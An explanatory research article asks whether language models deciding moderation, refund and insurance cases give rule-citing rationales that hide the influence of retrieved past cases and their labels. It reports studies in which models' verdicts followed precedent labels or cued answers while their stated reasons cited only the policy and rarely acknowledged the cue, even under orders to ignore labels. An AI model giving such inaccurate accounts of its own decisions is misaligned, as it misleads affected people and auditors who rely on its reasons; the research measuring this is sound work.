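# Do Rule-Citing Explanations Misreport Decisions Driven by Retrieved Examples?

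## What it means for an explanation to misreport a decision

Large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, can also decide cases. A model given a written policy and a flagged post, a refund request or an insurance claim can return a verdict, and a reason if asked. Many systems also show the model a few similar past cases with their outcomes, yet the reason it gives often cites only the policy. That doesn't establish that the policy produced the verdict, but experiments can do much to show whether it did.

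### One removed post

An invented neighborhood forum has one rule. Members may criticize what another member did, but moderators remove posts that attack the member personally. Someone writes, "Marek chaired the meeting like a man who has never seen an agenda." This post is the target, meaning the case to be decided.

Before the model receives the target, a search program compares it with the forum's past decisions and picks the three most similar posts. This step is called retrieval. Simple search programs score shared words, while others turn each text into a list of numbers and pick the texts whose numbers are closest. Here the search returns one post comparing the treasurer's accounts to a child's diary, one calling the newsletter editor allergic to commas, and one questioning whether the secretary could read a clock. The moderators removed all three, so each has the label REMOVE. A precedent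 is a past case that the model receives with the target. It consists of the facts (the old post) and usually the label (the recorded outcome).

The program then puts the rule, the three precedents and the target into one prompt. Including worked inputs and their answers in a prompt is called few-shot prompting, and each input-answer pair is a few-shot example. Each precedent is a few-shot example presented as a past decision. The examples affect only the answer to this prompt; they don't train the model or change its internal numbers. The model answers REMOVE and adds a sentence of explanation, called the rationale: "The post attacks another member personally, which the rule forbids."

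Class-RAG, a working moderation system described in *Case as Judge* (2026), draws on a library of safe and unsafe examples, which lets its operators patch the system in real time. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) collected rationales after the verdict, in a further turn of the conversation, using a prompt that required a short explanation and exact quotations from the policy. A model answering such a prompt will cite the policy regardless of what determined its verdict.

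### Justifying a verdict and reporting its cause

A reader can take the forum's rationale as a justification or as a causal report. As a justification, it means that the rule supports removal because a joke about Marek's competence is a personal attack. Anyone can check that against the rule and the post without knowing anything about the model. As a causal report, it means that the rule caused the removal. Checking that requires finding out what the model would have answered under other conditions.

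An explanation can justify a decision correctly and still misreport its cause. The joke about Marek may well be a personal attack even if the model would have removed any post that sat next to three removed posts. An explanation can also report the cause correctly while failing to justify the decision. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (Elbakian and Carton, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a model removes a comment as a personal attack because of a swear word, when the commenter was only praising a restaurant's barbecue. The swear word doesn't justify the removal, but citing it could be an accurate causal report, since it may have triggered the removal. Elbakian and Carton distinguish internal faithfulness, which concerns what an explanation reveals about the model's prediction, from external faithfulness, which concerns what a correct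 explanation reveals about whether the prediction is correct. They study external faithfulness, which is a sensible choice for an auditor looking for wrong verdicts but doesn't establish what caused them.

Most of the literature uses "faithful" only in the causal sense. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's underlying reasoning process, and distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation sounds to people. A faithful rationale therefore correctly reports what caused the verdict, whether or not the verdict is right.

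Researchers disagree about how closely an explanation must be tied to the cause of a decision. Elbakian and Carton consider every explanation that a model writes on request inherently unfaithful, because the model merely generates it alongside the answer, and their view leaves nothing to measure. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, use a weaker standard. They ask a model for an explanation that predicts its behavior, then test the prediction in a fresh session. In their example, a model rejects a résumé for a senior programming job. Asked for an edit that would reverse the answer, it changes the degree from biology to computer science. A new session accepts the edited résumé, so the explanation counts as faithful, regardless of how the model produced it. Across several open models and four datasets, their results varied with the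 model, the task and the type of explanation.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, turned the causal idea into a quantitative definition. In one example, they asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. Across 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders and left the rest of the question unchanged, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited traits, skills and age, but never gender.

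To score such cases, Matton and colleagues split a question into parts such as age or gender. They change the value of each part while keeping the rest fixed, and measure how far the distribution of the model's answers shifts, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence averaged over the possible changes. They then compare this causal effect with the probability that the model's explanations name the part as an influence. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two across all the parts. It is high when the explanations name influential parts often and parts with little influence rarely.

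The definition rests on Matton and colleagues' premise that an explanation which names some parts of the question implies, by omission, that the other parts had no influence. That is a fair reading of the nurse example, but the premise needs a limit, because every explanation omits nearly all the facts about a case. The forum's rationale, for example, also leaves out that the post was in English. An omission misleads only if the missing item made a difference that the reader would otherwise attribute to something else.

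A rationale misreports a decision when the precedents changed the verdict, but the rationale attributes the verdict to the rule and omits the precedents. If the forum's model had added "and moderators removed three similar posts," there would be no misreport, even if the labels had alone determined the verdict. There is also no misreport if the model would have reached the same verdict without the precedents.

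The kind of check that Madsen and colleagues use can miss a misreport. The forum's rationale implies that the post would stay up without the jibe. If a test confirms this, the rationale passes the check, but the removal may still have required both the jibe and the three REMOVE labels. Testing the cause that a rationale names will not reveal another cause that it omits, so the experimenter also has to vary the precedents.

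### Four ways for a precedent to act

Precedents can move a verdict by different routes, and how wrong a rule-only rationale is depends on the route.

The most direct way an example can drive a decision is label copying, in which the model repeats the answer attached to a similar example. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave few-shot examples random labels on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, and performance fell by only 0 to 5 points in nearly all models. The models benefited instead from seeing the set of possible answers, the kind of text and the format. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels instead of randomizing them. The accuracy of small models hardly changed, while that of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5% when every label was wrong, so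 it was mostly following the labels. But models that Google had further trained to follow instructions did not drop below chance accuracy, even with every label reversed.

*Z-ICL* (Lyu, Min and colleagues, 2022) reports that random labels did little harm when examples were chosen at random, but much more when the examples were close to the test input. When one example was identical to the test input and had a wrong label, GPT-J repeated that label 73.9% of the time and GPT-NeoX 81.7%. Retrieval deliberately selects examples close to the input, so it creates the conditions under which copying is strongest. These early experiments involved no written policy or stated reasons, but *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that labels can still matter when a policy is present, as they did for refund and claim requests in four of seven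 recent models.

When copying retrieved examples determines a decision, an explanation that cites only the rule gives a false account of what caused the decision. Under the same rule, the same post would have stayed up if a moderator had ruled differently on three old posts.

A precedent can also show how to read a vague term. The phrase "attack personally" does not settle whether a joke about someone's competence counts, but three earlier removals suggest that it does on this forum. People often use precedents this way, and some formal models of legal precedent let a past case bind any later case that is at least as strong for the winning side. If the model applies the rule in that sense, the rule did produce the verdict, but only under a reading that its text does not contain. An explanation that cites the rule and omits the precedents is then incomplete rather than false. The omission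 matters little to a member who accepts the reading, but it matters a lot to one who wants to contest the removal, because the reading is the only thing in dispute.

Reversing the labels will not distinguish these two routes. If the same three posts were labeled KEEP, they would suggest that mockery is permitted criticism, and the verdict could legitimately change for that reason. One way to separate the routes is to write the interpretation explicitly into the rule ("jokes about a member's competence count as personal attacks") and then reverse the labels again. If the verdict still follows the labels, their influence did not depend on the rule's vague wording.

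The facts of precedents can also influence a decision without labels. The joke about Marek looks mild next to three posts full of obscene abuse but harsh next to three polite complaints. The facts contrast measures this influence as the change in the approval rate when unlabeled precedents whose facts call for approval replace ones whose facts call for denial. A negative value means that the strong cases made the target look weak. Yao and colleagues found negative values and suggest two explanations. The model may infer from the strong cases what the target lacks, or the strong cases may raise the standard for approval.

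Whether the rationale is accurate depends on which of these accounts is right. Suppose the abusive posts all contain slurs, the target contains none, and the rule forbids only slurs. Then "the post contains no slur" is an accurate reason, even if the comparison drew attention to it. But suppose the examples changed how severe a post had to be to count as an attack. Then "too mild to be an attack" is a false report of the rule's role in the decision, because the rule sets no such threshold and the same post would have been judged a violation alongside different examples. In intermediate cases, the missing feature is relevant under the rule but not decisive, so the rationale is incomplete.

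The last way precedents can influence a verdict is by changing how often the model expects each answer. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) found that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, favored answers that were frequent in the prompt or appeared near its end. In one case, three quarters of the examples were positive but the negative one came last, and nearly 90% of the model's predictions were negative. This influence doesn't depend on the precedents' content. Three removed advertisements for used cars could tip the forum's verdict as well as three removed insults, so one way to test for it is to replace the precedents with irrelevant posts that have the same labels. When this influence drives the decision, a rationale that cites only the rule is false. A rationale that says "this resembles three posts that moderators removed" is also false, because the resemblance didn't affect the verdict.

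All of this assumes that the precedents affected the decision. If the model removes the post under every arrangement of precedents, and also with none, the rule-only rationale is accurate as far as the precedents are concerned.

### How many removals needed the labels

Suppose the forum's operator doubts the rationale and runs a swap test, an experiment that changes one part of the precedents, keeps everything else the same and records whether the verdict changes. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so the operator runs the model on the target 40 times. The three precedents are labeled REMOVE in 20 randomly chosen runs and KEEP in the other 20. The model removes the post in 18 of the 20 runs with REMOVE labels and in 4 of the 20 with KEEP labels. (These numbers, like the forum, are invented.)

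The simplest summary is the label effect, the change in the approval rate when the same precedents carry approving instead of denying labels. Approval here means keeping the post, and the rate rises from 10% to 80%, so the label effect is 70 percentage points. That figure compares the two sets of runs as groups, but each rationale explains a single run. The operator wants to know how many of the 18 removals would not have happened if the precedents had carried approving labels.

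Nobody can observe this directly, because each run has only one set of labels. But arithmetic sets a floor. Sort the runs by what each would return under both sets, and call the shares

- *a*, removal under either set of labels;
- *b*, removal only with REMOVE labels;
- *c*, removal only with KEEP labels;
- *d*, removal under neither.

The runs with REMOVE labels show that *a* + *b* = 0.9, and the runs with KEEP labels show that *a* + *c* = 0.2. Subtract one from the other and *b* − *c* = 0.7. Since *c* cannot be less than zero, *b* is at least 0.7. Among the removals that occurred with REMOVE labels, the share that needed those labels is *b* / (*a* + *b*), and therefore at least

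(0.9 − 0.2) / 0.9 = 0.78,

or 78%, which is 14 of the 18. There is a ceiling as well. Every run in *b* keeps the post under KEEP labels, and only 80% of runs do that, so the share is at most 0.8 / 0.9, or 89%. If no run ever goes against its labels, *c* is zero and the answer is exactly 78%.

Tian and Pearl give the general form of this result in *Probabilities of Causation* (2013). They call the quantity the probability of necessity, which is the probability that the effect would have been absent without the cause, given that both occurred. If all 18 rationales cite the rule and no precedent, at least 14 of them are misreports, but we can't tell from the bound which ones.

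The 78% figure holds only if the labels were assigned to runs at random and the groups differed in nothing else, including the model version, the rule, the three posts and how they were ordered. It also depends on 0.9 and 0.2 being exact, and 20 runs per group are too few to establish that. A standard 95% interval for the 70-point gap runs from about 40 to 84 points. An operator who wanted to rely on the 78% would need many more runs.

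The floor also depends on which runs are used for comparison. Suppose the operator adds 20 runs in which the same precedents carry no labels, and the model removes the post in 12 of them. The floor is then (0.9 − 0.6) / 0.9, or 33%. If the model removes the post in 17 of 20 further runs with no precedents at all, the floor against those runs is (0.9 − 0.85) / 0.9, or about 6%. Since the model usually removes the post when given only the rule, most of the 70-point gap comes from KEEP labels making removal less likely. Anyone who reports the 78% should add that these removals depended on the labels being REMOVE rather than KEEP.

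*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that the choice of comparison needs its own justification, and names three kinds of grounds: explanatory (what the explanation is meant to explain), institutional (what the rules require someone to disclose) and normative (what purpose the disclosure serves). Its test case is the adverse action notice, in which a US lender gives an applicant the reasons for a refusal. By this argument, the right comparison for the forum depends on what a member wants to know. A member who suspects that moderators wrongly removed the three old posts needs the comparison with KEEP labels, while one who wants to know whether the rule was enough by itself needs the comparison without precedents. On the invented numbers, the rationale does rather well in the second comparison.

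### What the law asks for

Two pieces of European law show why someone on the receiving end might care about the cause as well as the justification.

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act (Council of the European Union, 2022) requires hosting services to give affected users a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when they remove or demote content, cut off payments or suspend an account because the content is illegal or breaks the service's terms. For a breach of terms, the statement must refer to the contractual ground and explain why the content is incompatible with it, which a sound justification does. Where applicable, the statement must also include information on the use of automated means. It must also contain "the facts and circumstances relied on in taking the decision," so it has to describe what caused the decision as well as what justifies it.

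Article 17 does not mention past cases, so it is unclear whether "relied on" covers three old posts in a database. The details it lists under facts and circumstances concern whether the decision followed a notice or the provider's own investigation. In a complaint concerning YouTube, GFF, a German civil-liberties organization, reads the clause as a duty to let users understand the key factual basis of the decision. This is an advocate's reading rather than a ruling, and it concerns the restricted content. The article's purpose favors including past cases. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes statements of reasons as a tool for users to understand moderation decisions and potentially challenge them, and Article 17 itself requires enough precision for users to exercise their means of redress effectively. A member who receives only the forum's rationale will argue that a joke about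 an agenda is no personal attack. Her best argument may be that moderators got the three old cases wrong, but nothing in the rationale would lead her to it.

The other source is the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment found her not creditworthy. The assessment company later gave her information that pointed to very good credit standing. The Viennese court that referred the case saw clear indications that this information was factually wrong, so the dispute was partly about an explanation that did not match the decision.

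The Court of Justice held that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people in her position a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their personal data to reach the result. The word "actually" rules out an account of some other procedure that would have supported the same result. Neither a bare formula nor a description of every step is sufficient, because neither is concise and intelligible. A national court may find it sufficient for the company to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result.

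That last option is a swap test, but it changes only the applicant's own data. "With a higher income you would have got the contract" can be true even if the labels on three strangers' files were just as necessary to the refusal. The ruling's wording can support either side of an argument about precedents, because retrieving old files is part of the procedure actually applied, yet the Court ties the explanation to the person's own data and how the system used them. The right is also narrower than Article 17. The ruling concerns decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, which fits a credit refusal better than the deletion of a joke.

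An explanation that named its precedents would raise another problem, because precedents are usually other people's cases. If a company believes that the information it owes an applicant contains protected third-party data, the Court requires it to give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant gets to see.

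## Refund and claim decisions shown with past cases

Yao and colleagues ran swap tests on refund, warranty and insurance requests, with a written policy in every prompt. One request comes from an Airbnb guest who rented an apartment for five nights and found that the hot water ran out after about ten minutes of showering. The guest reported this on the first day, sent a video and stayed. The host replied that the tank is small and refills in an hour.

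The prompt paraphrased Airbnb's refund policy as numbered criteria. Criterion 3 covers an advertised special amenity that is missing or doesn't work, but it excludes minor inconveniences. Ten minutes of hot water could count as either a faulty amenity or a minor inconvenience. The paraphrase made the choice more all-or-nothing than it is in practice, because Airbnb's *Rebooking and refund policy for homes* (2025) allows partial refunds based on the problem's severity. The model had to answer APPROVE or DENY and give a one-sentence reason.

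Yao and colleagues tested V4.1 Flash, the smallest model in a new DeepSeek family (DeepSeek, 2026). Without precedents, it approved the refund in three of six runs. They then added three precedents, each a near-copy of the request with weaker facts. In one, the shower head sprayed a little to one side. In another, the guests had emptied the tank by leaving the hot tap on for an hour. In the third, they complained three weeks after checkout, with no evidence. V4.1 Flash approved the refund in none of six runs when these precedents were labeled DENY, and in all six when they were labeled APPROVE. In one of those approvals, the model's stated reason was that the hot water is "a special amenity that does not function (criterion 3)."

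With the labels removed, V4.1 Flash again approved all six times, and the sampled reason again cited criterion 3. Yao and colleagues then replaced the weak cases with strong ones, still unlabeled: a host who canceled the day before check-in, a winter stay with no hot water, and an apartment with no running water. With these cases, the model approved in none of six runs and called the guest's problem a minor inconvenience, which is the exception in criterion 3. The model therefore used criterion 3 to justify approvals with and without labels, and also to justify denials. A guest who received only the reason could not tell whether the labels, the facts of the other cases, or neither had affected the decision.

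### Sixty-five close calls

The hot-water refund, whose six runs prove little on their own, is one of 65 targets. Yao and colleagues paraphrased nine public policies into five or six criteria each. Two were Apple's warranty and its AppleCare+ plan, and the others came from Airbnb, Steam, eBay, Best Buy, Southwest Airlines, Allianz travel insurance and the US tax authority. They wrote 310 candidate requests with an AI assistant and had V4.1 Flash decide each one four times without precedents. They kept those it approved one, two or three times.

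For each target case, the experimenters wrote six precedents by changing one to five of the target's details. Under the policy, the facts of three precedents call for approval and the facts of the other three call for denial. Three annotators who hadn't helped write the precedents judged 70 of them from the policy alone, and their consensus matched the intended answer every time. Because the precedents were clear cases, even though the targets weren't, the experimenters could attach plainly wrong labels to them and vary the labels independently of the facts.

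V4.1 Flash decided every target six times in each condition. Without precedents it approved 51.5% of the time. With precedents, its approval rates were:

| Facts of the three precedents | With DENY labels | Without labels | With APPROVE labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for denial | 32.1% | 58.5% | 76.7% |
| Call for approval | 6.4% | 34.6% | 40.0% |

The label effect, the gap between the DENY and APPROVE columns, is 44.6 points in the top row and 33.6 in the bottom row, an average of 39.1. It was positive under each of the nine policies. The effect was 53.7 points under the policies of six fictional organizations, so familiarity with the real policies doesn't explain it. In another experiment with the fictional policies, letting the model reason in writing before it answered reduced the effect from 55.1 to 37.5 points.

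Part of this could be sensible use of precedent. A company that refunded guests who had emptied the tank themselves should also refund a guest whose tank is too small. If it refused a guest who had no running water, it has even less reason to refund one who gets ten minutes of hot water. Wrong labels changed approval in ways that fit these inferences. Compared with the same cases unlabeled, APPROVE labels on weak cases raised approval by 18.2 points, and DENY labels on strong cases lowered it by 28.2.

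They don't account for the drop in approval, from 58.5% to 32.1%, when the weak cases were correctly labeled DENY. Refusing a guest who complained three weeks late implies nothing about one who complained on the first day. The model may have inferred that the company is strict in general, but then that strictness, which appears nowhere in the criteria, was part of the real reason for its decisions.

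Another test by Yao and colleagues makes that inference unlikely to explain most of the effect. They paired each target request with the near-copies of a different request under the same policy. Those cases came from the same company and carried the same labels, so they gave just as much evidence of strictness or generosity. But the label effect fell from 39.6 points to 6.3, with a 95% interval that included zero. The result also counts against the frequency of each answer in the prompt as the main cause, since both sets of precedents contained three identical labels. Most of the effect depends on precedents that closely resemble the target. The test doesn't show whether the model copied their labels or used them as a guide to the disputed criterion, since either would produce this pattern.

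DENY labels also had a larger effect than APPROVE labels, lowering approval by 26 to 28 points compared with unlabeled cases, while APPROVE labels raised it by 5 to 18. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) found the reverse when a language model graded answers to questions about videos. When three of the model's four examples were acceptances, its acceptance rate rose 20 to 30 points above that of human annotators, but when three were rejections, the rate hardly changed. The study used a small, older model and only one set of examples for each direction, so its result doesn't establish which direction is typical, and an operator would have to test both.

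### Telling the model to ignore the labels

Yao and colleagues tested two instructions. The label effect was 39.0 points in a fresh run without either one. It fell to 21.8 points with a warning that past decisions may have been recorded wrongly and that the written criteria determine the decision. It fell to 29.1 points with a direct order to ignore recorded decisions and use only the criteria and the facts of the current request.

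Leaving past cases out of a rationale is more serious when the operator has directly ordered the model not to base decisions on them. Without that order, one can argue that the cases were a legitimate guide to what the criteria mean, so a rationale citing only a criterion is incomplete rather than false. Once the order is given, a rationale that cites only criterion 3 implies that the model complied, even though changing the cases' labels still shifts approval by 29 points.

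### Seven models

Yao and colleagues repeated the swaps on three Claude models from Anthropic and three GPT models from OpenAI. In the original set of near-copies, the strong cases were often decided on a different criterion from the one in dispute, such as a canceled booking when the dispute was about hot water. They also wrote another set, the same-rule set, which changes only details that bear on the disputed criterion. The table gives both effects in percentage points, with parentheses where the 95% interval included zero.

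| Model | Label effect, original set | Label effect, same-rule set | Facts contrast, original set | Facts contrast, same-rule set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | +51.9 | −23.8 | (−12.1) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | +31.3 | −22.1 | −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | +23.1 | −27.2 | −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | (−4.4) | (−3.6) | −19.0 | −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | +36.4 | −19.5 | −30.3 |
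| GPT-6.1 Terra | (+3.8) | (+2.3) | −12.8 | −25.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | (−3.1) | −7.9 | −27.2 | −41.0 |

Four of the seven models followed the labels. Opus and Sol, the largest models in their families, did not, and neither did the mid-sized Terra. With the same-rule set, Sol moved slightly away from the labels. These models differ in more than size, so the table doesn't establish that larger models are unaffected by the labels.

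The effects may also be missing because the targets, which Yao and colleagues had picked because V4.1 Flash was unsure about them, were easy for other models. They were easy for Sol, which without precedents gave the annotators' answer in 94.9% of its decisions on the targets the annotators had judged. A label is unlikely to change an answer that a model is already sure of. But the facts of the same precedents shifted Sol's approval rate by 27 and 41 points, so its decisions were far from fixed, even though the precedents' outcomes had little effect on them.

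The labels could also have changed individual verdicts even though their average effect was near zero. With the same-rule set, APPROVE labels raised Opus's approval rate for 11 requests and lowered it for 20. Chance must account for some of those shifts, and perhaps most, because each condition had only three runs per request.

### Past cases without labels

The facts contrast was negative in every row of the table. A request did worse next to strong cases than next to weak ones, even when the cases had no outcomes attached. Unlike the label effect, this effect didn't require near-copies of the target. When V4.1 Flash was given another request's precedents, the contrast shrank from −30.3 to −16.7 points but remained detectable.

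*AMEL* (2026) tested how earlier messages in a conversation affect a model's judgments and found a similar push away from the surrounding material. Models went along with messages that leaned toward the correct answer but moved away from messages that leaned against it.

Yao and colleagues also found that the comparison affected V4.1 Flash's decisions almost equally for targets that the annotators would approve and targets that they would deny (−24.6 and −25.0 points). This result doesn't show whether the model infers what the target lacks or raises its standard for approval. Sol agreed with the annotators less often when it saw unlabeled precedents than when it saw none, whichever cases were used as precedents.

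This makes "minor inconvenience" a questionable reason in the hot-water refund case. The phrase sounds like a judgment about the guest's shower, but V4.1 Flash used it when the cases shown included an apartment with no water at all. When shown weaker cases, it called the same shower a non-functioning amenity. If the comparison raised the standard, an accurate reason would have been that the problem was minor compared with the three cases shown. Removing outcomes from a case database would not solve this, because the facts of the cases alone are enough to change the verdict.

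### Wrong labels in a case store

In all the tests so far, the experimenters chose the precedents the model saw. In a deployed system, a search program would choose them, so Yao and colleagues stored all 780 near-copies and had a keyword search fetch the three best matches under each target's policy. For 61 of the 65 targets, all three matches were near-copies of that target.

Labeling every retrieved case APPROVE instead of DENY raised V4.1 Flash's approval rate by 71.0 points. A more realistic test, which reversed every correct label as if all the records were wrong, shifted decisions by 24.9 points toward the wrong labels. This shift is smaller partly because a search can return both approvals and denials, and reversing a mixed set leaves it mixed. After Yao and colleagues removed near-copies of each target case from the store, the shift was still 15.6 points. They detected no such shift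 in Opus or Sol.

The smaller figure is probably closer to what happens in practice, since few companies have three near-copies of every request they receive. But Yao and colleagues wrote all the stored cases for the study, and nobody has yet run the test on a company's actual records.

Correcting the records wouldn't help every model. On the targets that the annotators had judged, reversing the stored labels reduced V4.1 Flash's agreement with the annotators by 23.9 points. But Opus and Sol agreed with the annotators less often when they saw correctly labeled precedents than when they saw none, by 19.7 and 15.4 points respectively. For Opus, reversing the labels raised agreement with the annotators by 12.0 points.

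*Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (Bodner, 2026) measured how wrong labels affect models that classify texts and return a probability for each option but no explanation. When 30% of the examples in the store carried a wrong but plausible label, accuracy fell by 7.0 points in Jev, a commercial model, and by an average of 12.6 points in six others. In Jev, relabeling correct examples did 13.1 points more harm than deleting them, so a wrong label does damage beyond the loss of a good example. Checking a random tenth of the store recovered only 0.7 points, which makes random checks a weak defense. If the rationales from a system like V4.1 Flash cite only the policy, its operator can't expect to find the bad records from them either.

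### How many approvals needed the labels

The lower-bound formula from the previous section turns the approval rates into a statement about individual verdicts. Take the precedents whose facts call for denial. With APPROVE labels on them, V4.1 Flash approved the target in 76.7% of runs. Compared with DENY labels, the share of those approvals that needed the APPROVE labels is at least

(76.7 − 32.1) / 76.7 = 58%.

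Compared with no labels, it is at least

(76.7 − 58.5) / 76.7 = 24%.

V4.1 Flash approved the request in 299 of 390 runs. At least 174 of those approvals would have been denials if the same precedents had been labeled DENY, and at least 71 would have been denials if the precedents had carried no labels.

The two answers differ because DENY labels also influence the decision. Removing APPROVE labels lowers the approval rate by 18.2 points, and adding DENY labels in their place lowers it by another 26.4. The 58% reflects both changes, so it includes approvals that V4.1 Flash would also have given if the past cases had no labels. Only the 24% isolates approvals that depended on having an APPROVE label rather than no label. The gap is wider for precedents whose facts call for approval, at least 84% when compared with DENY labels and at least 14% when compared with no labels. It was as wide as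 possible in the six runs on the hot-water refund, where every approval depended on the labels not being DENY but none needed APPROVE labels, because the model also approved every time without labels.

The choice of comparison affects whether the labels meet a legal standard for responsibility. Tian and Pearl note in *Probabilities of Causation* that courts have often held someone responsible for a harm when exposure more than doubled its risk, the point at which the floor passes 50%. APPROVE labels multiplied the approval rate by 2.4 compared with DENY labels, which makes them responsible for a typical approval by that standard, but by only 1.3 compared with no labels, which leaves the question open.

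The same calculation is worth doing for denials, because people seldom ask why they got a refund. V4.1 Flash denied the target in 67.9% of runs when the weak precedents carried their DENY labels, and in 41.5% when they carried no labels. At least 39% of the denials in the labeled runs therefore depended on the labels. These labels were all correct, as they would be in a well-kept database.

All of these floors come from averages over the 65 requests, in which opposite shifts cancel out. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (Zhang, Wang and Miao, 2025) gives an example with two groups of equal size. A cause raises the rate of an outcome from 10% to 40% in the first group and lowers it from 80% to 10% in the second. On average the cause makes the outcome rarer, so the simple formula gives a floor of zero. But four fifths of the outcomes that occur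 with the cause are in the first group, and at least three quarters of those would not have occurred without it, so calculating by group gives a floor of 60%.

Doing the same calculation separately for each request could raise the floors for V4.1 Flash and might reveal label-dependent verdicts in Opus. But it would require many more than three or six runs per request. The formula keeps positive differences and sets negative ones to zero, so with few runs it would count random variation as influence.

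The floors also don't carry over to a company's whole caseload, because Yao and colleagues left out the 245 candidate requests that V4.1 Flash had decided the same way four times out of four. Other experiments suggest that labels and context matter less in such cases. In *AMEL*, earlier messages shifted judgments more when the models were uncertain about an item. Bodner found that wrong labels lowered Jev's accuracy by 15.5 points where its top probability had been between 0.5 and 0.8, but by 5.3 points where it had been higher. Still, labels also affected requests that V4.1 Flash usually decided the same way. When it decided the 65 targets another 34 times each without precedents, 41 of them had approval rates below 25% or above 75%, and the label effect on those was 41.5 points.

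A lower bound on approvals that depended on past cases' labels is also a lower bound on misreports only if the rationales leave out those cases. Yao and colleagues asked for a rationale with every decision but printed only three, all shortened and all from the hot-water refund. None of these excerpts mentions a past case, which is unsurprising because the prompt told the model to apply the written criteria and allowed it one sentence. But three excerpts can't establish how often the thousands of other rationales named the labels, and the study doesn't report this acknowledgment rate. So although the study shows that past cases changed verdicts, we don't know how many rationales concealed their influence.

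### Checking a reason against the rules

A reader who has only the stated reason can at least compare it with the policy. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for tens of thousands of answers. In its opening example, two answers correctly reject a claim, but only the second gives a sound reason. The first relies on a missed deadline, although a valid waiver had removed that obstacle. The second recognizes the waiver and rejects the claim because it falls outside the coverage.

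Six openly available models answered 904 prompts about policies, contracts, administrative rules and basketball transactions, 16 times each. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, extracted what each answer's written reasoning stated, and a fixed program compared this with a reference for the case. To count as complete, the reasoning had to judge every required condition correctly, apply the right rules, support its judgments with evidence and combine them properly. The final answer also had to be right.

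On average, 40.2% of the correct answers had incomplete grounds, ranging from 24.8% for the best of the six models to 76.7% for the worst. Legal professionals who reviewed 720 answers agreed with the automatic labels 87% of the time. Asking the models to cover every condition, rule and piece of evidence lowered the average by only one or two percentage points. The best language model used as a grader ranked a complete answer above an incomplete one only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

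The benchmark can mark a model's grounds as incomplete even when its argument is valid. In one contract case, three conditions had to hold, so the failure of any one settled the answer. A model judged all three correctly, but its final step mentioned only the one that failed. Such cases account for only a small part of the total, since the average was still 35.7% when Zhao and colleagues dropped the requirement about combining the judgments.

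None of this measures misreporting. The prompts contained no past decisions, and Zhao and colleagues told their graders to assess the stated grounds, not the model's unobserved reasoning. An answer to the hot-water request could state that the listing advertised hot water, that the hot water doesn't work, and that the guest complained in time, sent a video and didn't cause the problem. If the reference answer were APPROVE, those grounds could pass every check. They would be just as likely to pass even if V4.1 Flash would have denied the refund after seeing past cases labeled DENY.

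One could deny the refund on equally complete grounds by changing a single judgment and calling ten minutes of hot water a minor inconvenience. The benchmark can mark one decision correct only because it has a reference answer. For 35 of the 40 targets that Yao and colleagues gave their annotators, the policy does not directly decide the request, so checking the reason against the rules is least informative for the requests where past cases changed the verdict. The contract answer's grounds, by contrast, fail the completeness check but may accurately report the cause, if the one failed condition produced the verdict.

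## Misleading examples and labels that models rarely mention

Older experiments count how many rationales mention what influenced the answer, which Yao and colleagues didn't do for the precedents. Researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with an added cue that points to a particular answer. The cue may be a wrongly labeled few-shot example, a mark beside one option or somebody's opinion. The acknowledgment rate is the share of rationales that credit the cue, among the questions on which the model switched to the cued answer. Few of these experiments include a written policy, so they show how well models report influences in general.

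In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in multiple-choice few-shot examples so that the correct answer was always A. Models of that time, such as GPT-3.5, then leaned toward A on the next question and wrote step-by-step reasoning to support it, almost never mentioning the pattern. Those models are long out of date, but later studies still use the design.

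### A wrong label on a copied question

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, used it to compare ordinary chat models with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. This written working, called a chain of thought, serves as the rationale here. They tested three reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, a Gemini and a Qwen) and seven ordinary ones on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

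One of Chua and Evans's seven cues resembles a mislabeled precedent. The prompt contains worked examples, including the target question itself with a wrong answer, and warns that some labels may be wrong. They examined only cases in which the model switched to the cued answer. For example, when asked which culture people once called the temple-mound builders, a model might answer "Mississippian" without the cue and "Hohokam" after seeing an example with that label. Some switches happen by chance, since merely adding "Please answer this question:" changed between 1% and 4% of answers.

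They use another language model to check each chain of thought for a statement that the cue changed the choice. Repeating the example's text doesn't count, and neither does remarking that the example gives Hohokam but the answer would have been Hohokam anyway.

The table gives the results for the mislabeled example. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the share of questions on which a model switched without acknowledging the example.

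| Model | Switched to the wrong label | Acknowledgment rate | Switched without acknowledging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, reasoning | 21.8% | 48.8% | 11.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 9.5% | 25.4% | 7.1% |
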